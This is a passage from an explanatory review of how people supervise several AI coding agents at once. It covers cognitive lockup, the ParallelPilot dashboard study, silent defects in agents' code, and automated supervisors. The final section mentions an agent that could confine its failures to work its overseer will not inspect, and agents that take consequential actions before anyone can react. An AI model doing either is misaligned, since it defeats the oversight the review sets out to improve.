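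More recent work treats switching as a trade-off between stability and flexibility. People who focus firmly on one task are harder to distract but slower to switch to another. Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails*, had 48 people keep a cursor on target while watching gauges, answering radio calls and managing fuel. In some conditions automation controlled the cursor, either reliably or with failures half the time. They encouraged stability by telling participants that the weather was stormy and the cursor came first, and flexibility by telling them that the weather was good and all tasks mattered equally. Feedback scores rewarded participants for moving their eyes between tasks less often under the stability instructions and more often under the flexibility instructions.

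When the automation was reliable, people did better overall in the flexible condition. When it was unreliable, people in the stable condition controlled the cursor better during the first two seconds after taking over, but did worse on the other tasks. The benefit to cursor control was small, as the average error rounds to 0.07 in both conditions.

This experiment does measure behaviour after a fault, but only for those two seconds. It does not test lockup, because participants in the stable condition put the cursor first on instruction, and a more urgent fault never occurred to draw them away.

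In *The Dynamics of Stability and Flexibility* (2025), participants worked on a continuing task while remembering to respond differently to certain events. The study did not involve equipment faults. According to a computational model of their performance, having to stay flexible took attention away from the continuing task, and time pressure could make people worse at detecting and responding to rare but critical events.

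That may explain part of the disagreement over time pressure and lockup. In the ship-fire experiment, a new fire was hard to miss, so a deadline could affect little besides the decision to switch. When a supervisor has to remember to look for a rare problem, time pressure could delay noticing it in the first place.

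## Studies of people supervising several AI agents

Most of the evidence about people who supervise several AI agents comes from parallel AI coding, in which a software developer gives one coding agent a task and starts a second agent on something else while the first one works. Any of the agents may need help while the developer is busy with another, as with the subsystems of a plant. But many of the agents' faults do no damage while they go unattended; an agent that has stopped to ask a question, for example, only loses time.

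*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly supervise several AI agents at once. Half were PhD interns, and the rest were engineers, researchers and managers. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions at once. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who described handing small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. They mostly started extra agents to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for one to finish.

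All 14 developers found it a burden to coordinate and monitor the sessions. One relied on glancing to the side and sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in a single session. Another would concentrate on one window and then forget what they had asked the agent in the other to do. Developers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked for clarification, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. They most consistently missed questions and errors, which needed an immediate response, and would come across a session and find it stuck.

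Few broader figures exist on how many agents one person runs. In Stack Overflow's survey *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% the year before. Daily use was more common with several specialised agents (85%) than with a single agent (54%), but these percentages don't show how many agents people ran at once. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared codebase, that agents submitted. It finds that 79% were open at the same time as another agent's. But a pull request can stay open for review long after the agent has finished, and several people may be running agents on the same codebase. The interviews' figure of three sessions is more useful here, although it comes from a small group of early adopters.

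### An experiment with a planning tool and a dashboard

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside a developer's existing coding agents. Its planning interface reads a list of tickets (short descriptions of features to build or bugs to fix), works out which depend on each other or would change the same file, and proposes which agent should do what and in what order. A logger records and summarises each session. A dashboard shows each task as a card, which turns yellow and blinks if the agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long. The card turns green when the agent reports that it has finished, and prompts the developer to check the result.

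Sixteen developers from the company tried the tool in August 2026. Nearly all described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel coding. In a survey beforehand, 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 10 were unsure when to intervene. Each then had 20 minutes to complete six tickets with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes to complete six on a different project using only GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Half used ParallelPilot first.

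| Average per participant, unless stated | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
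| Success in redirecting agents (self-rated, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Participants completed 63% more tickets per minute with the tool, but neither their sense of control nor their success in redirecting agents improved significantly.

The plan may have contributed more to the extra tickets than the blinking cards did. Long and colleagues found that participants who reported better coordination tended to complete more tickets, while those who reported better monitoring tended to feel more efficient. These correlations are exploratory, and the experiment tested the whole tool at once, so it can't separate the effects of its parts. The number of agents may have risen to about three because ParallelPilot's default plan uses three. The figure of 3.25 is not a measured fan-out, since the experiment didn't push participants to the point where they could no longer keep up.

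Participants' comments suggest why noticing more didn't make them feel more in control. One said they tended to keep moving forward with the plan instead of inspecting an agent's work. Others said that checking each session by hand had helped them remember what each agent was doing. Summaries make it easier to see that an agent needs help, but developers who have relied on them may have more to relearn about what the agent was doing before they can help.

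The gains are less certain for everyday work because of the experiment's other limits. All participants came from one company and worked in short blocks, with little time to forget what an agent had been doing. They did not have to review or merge the code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change in the code, but did not measure how well participants had verified the change.

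### Lockup, or status hidden in other windows

The missed alerts could be cases of cognitive lockup, or the developers may not have seen that anything was wrong because the alerts were in another window or buried in a long log.

The developer who missed alerts when absorbed in one session sounds like someone in lockup. Ten of the 14 developers had arranged their screens so that they could check every session at a glance, and missed updates were a problem with every arrangement, so hidden windows can't be the whole explanation. But changes could be hard to notice even in a visible window. Some developers had shrunk their windows until the details were easy to miss, and several relied on noticing that a small activity indicator had stopped moving, which is much more like a drifting gauge than a fire symbol appearing on a picture of a ship.

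Other details favour poor visibility as the explanation. Developers who came across a stuck session had evidently not known it was stuck, so they had not knowingly put off dealing with it. Long and colleagues also report that people missed updates when they turned away from their current task, which is nearly the opposite of being unable to leave it. Participants rated themselves much better at noticing when agents needed them once they had the dashboard, although a blinking card might also get the attention of someone absorbed in another session.

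People can miss these signals even when they follow only one agent. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of AI agents at a large technology company. One of them missed the end of an agent's run "all the time", despite watching for it. Poor visibility therefore seems to explain most of the missed alerts better than lockup does, though lockup may contribute. The operators in the 1989 study could look at a second fault without acting on it, but the interviews don't show that developers did the same.

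A brief search of recent preprints found no experiment that gives supervisors of AI agents two overlapping faults and times their response to the second. The ParallelPilot experiment did not report this delay either, but its logger stores prompts and replies with their times, so similar records could show how long each agent's question went unanswered. A proper test would have one agent fail while a developer was repairing another agent's work. The developer would click to acknowledge the new fault, as Meij's participants did with fires. The researchers would vary how close the first repair was to completion and how long the second repair could safely wait.

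### Checking the right agent and still missing the fault

A supervisor who reaches the right agent in time still has to find out what is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Looks Fine to Me*, with only one agent to supervise. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

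In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a usable result:

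| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means, for a total of 28 out of 71. The largest group of failures came from generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code, and few came from not checking at all. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognize what it meant.

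Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. The success rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to programming in general. But the gap between confidence and success is a problem for people supervising several agents, because a supervisor who feels sure about one agent's work will move on to another even if the first agent's work still has a defect.

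Careful checking also takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. Still, if an agent could run alone for 20 minutes, an interaction time of 5.8 minutes would give a fan-out of about 4.4, while 10.8 minutes would give about 2.9. A developer who seems able to supervise four agents may be checking their work too lightly.

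### Better displays and ranked alerts

If supervisors miss faults because they can't see them, they need a better display, but not one that shows everything. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Passi and Singh argue for a few cues that help a person recognise a failure while there is still time to act. In a biology laboratory they observed, a researcher checked the analysis of a walking fly with a plot of its left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong.

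Ranked alerts could also help reduce cognitive lockup. Participants in the ship-fire experiment did not know how long the urgent fire could wait, but an alert could show a supervisor how long an agent's fault can wait. The supervisor would then have less reason to risk finishing the current repair first.

But a display can rank only detected faults. ParallelPilot checks for silence, errors, questions and reports of completion. An agent that has misunderstood its task and is doing the wrong thing triggers none of these until it reports that it has finished. Passi and Singh describe an agent that was asked to calculate the average speed of each fly and then average across the group. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, and by chance its answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Grunde-McLaughlin,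 Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, likewise found that people could rely too much on an agent when its overall process looked reasonable.

Even a correct warning may not prevent a mistake. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, *Coding with "Enemy"* (Ye, Zou and colleagues, 2026), in which 56% accepted malicious code from an agent despite explicit warnings. Some agents also act too fast for a warning to help. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving agents, includes cases where an agent completed a consequential action before anyone could reasonably have reacted.

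### Fewer agents per person

A person who supervises fewer agents has more time to attend to the others when one needs a long repair. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give a related reason to limit each person's load. They argue that supervising automated systems wears down the attention and skill it requires, so better tools are necessary but not enough. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use, so it is uncertain how quickly the attention and skill of people supervising several agents would decline.

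Limiting the number of agents a person supervises reduces output and may not make the person much more attentive. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had one agent each and still left most of the silent defects in place. People with fewer agents may also spend the spare time on something else. In an experiment by Pu and colleagues, 16 participants worked with an agent to make short videos or web applications. They left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits, though the median wait was 76 seconds. They texted partners, answered managers' questions and looked at lunch menus.

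Pu and colleagues added a side chat that pointed out decisions the agent had made without being told to and suggested what to do next. With it, participants left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits, although they also reported a higher mental workload. The side chat is a promising way to keep people's attention on one agent, but it could be a problem for someone supervising several, because a person absorbed in one agent's work may find it harder to leave when another agent needs help.

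### Automated supervisors

Neither a good display nor a modest limit on the number of agents will let one person follow hundreds of them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats the supervisor's attention as a scarce resource that should go to the agents and decisions that most need it. He suggests that automated supervisors could help when human attention runs out. ParallelPilot already does a little of this by using a language model to read the agents' logs and select which cards should blink. Its users could still open any session and check it themselves, but a person supervising hundreds of agents would see little except what the automated supervisor passed on.

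The person would then never hear about a fault that the automated supervisor misses, and would have no reason to look for it. Foster himself points out that the supervisor might miss the most serious faults if it is less capable than the agents it oversees. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what work its overseer will not inspect could confine its failures to that work. They propose planting known errors in agents' work to test whether human reviewers catch them. The same test would estimate how many errors an automated supervisor misses, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

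Developers can also reduce the harm from a late response, whether the supervisor is a person or a machine. Foster suggests enforcing the most important limits with a small, separate program that blocks forbidden actions no matter what the agent decides. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that agents stop for explicit approval before taking a consequential step. An agent about to overwrite other agents' files would then wait for its supervisor, and a supervisor in lockup would lose time instead of files. However, every stop adds another alert, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers would therefore have to reserve these stops for the few actions that are hard to undo.
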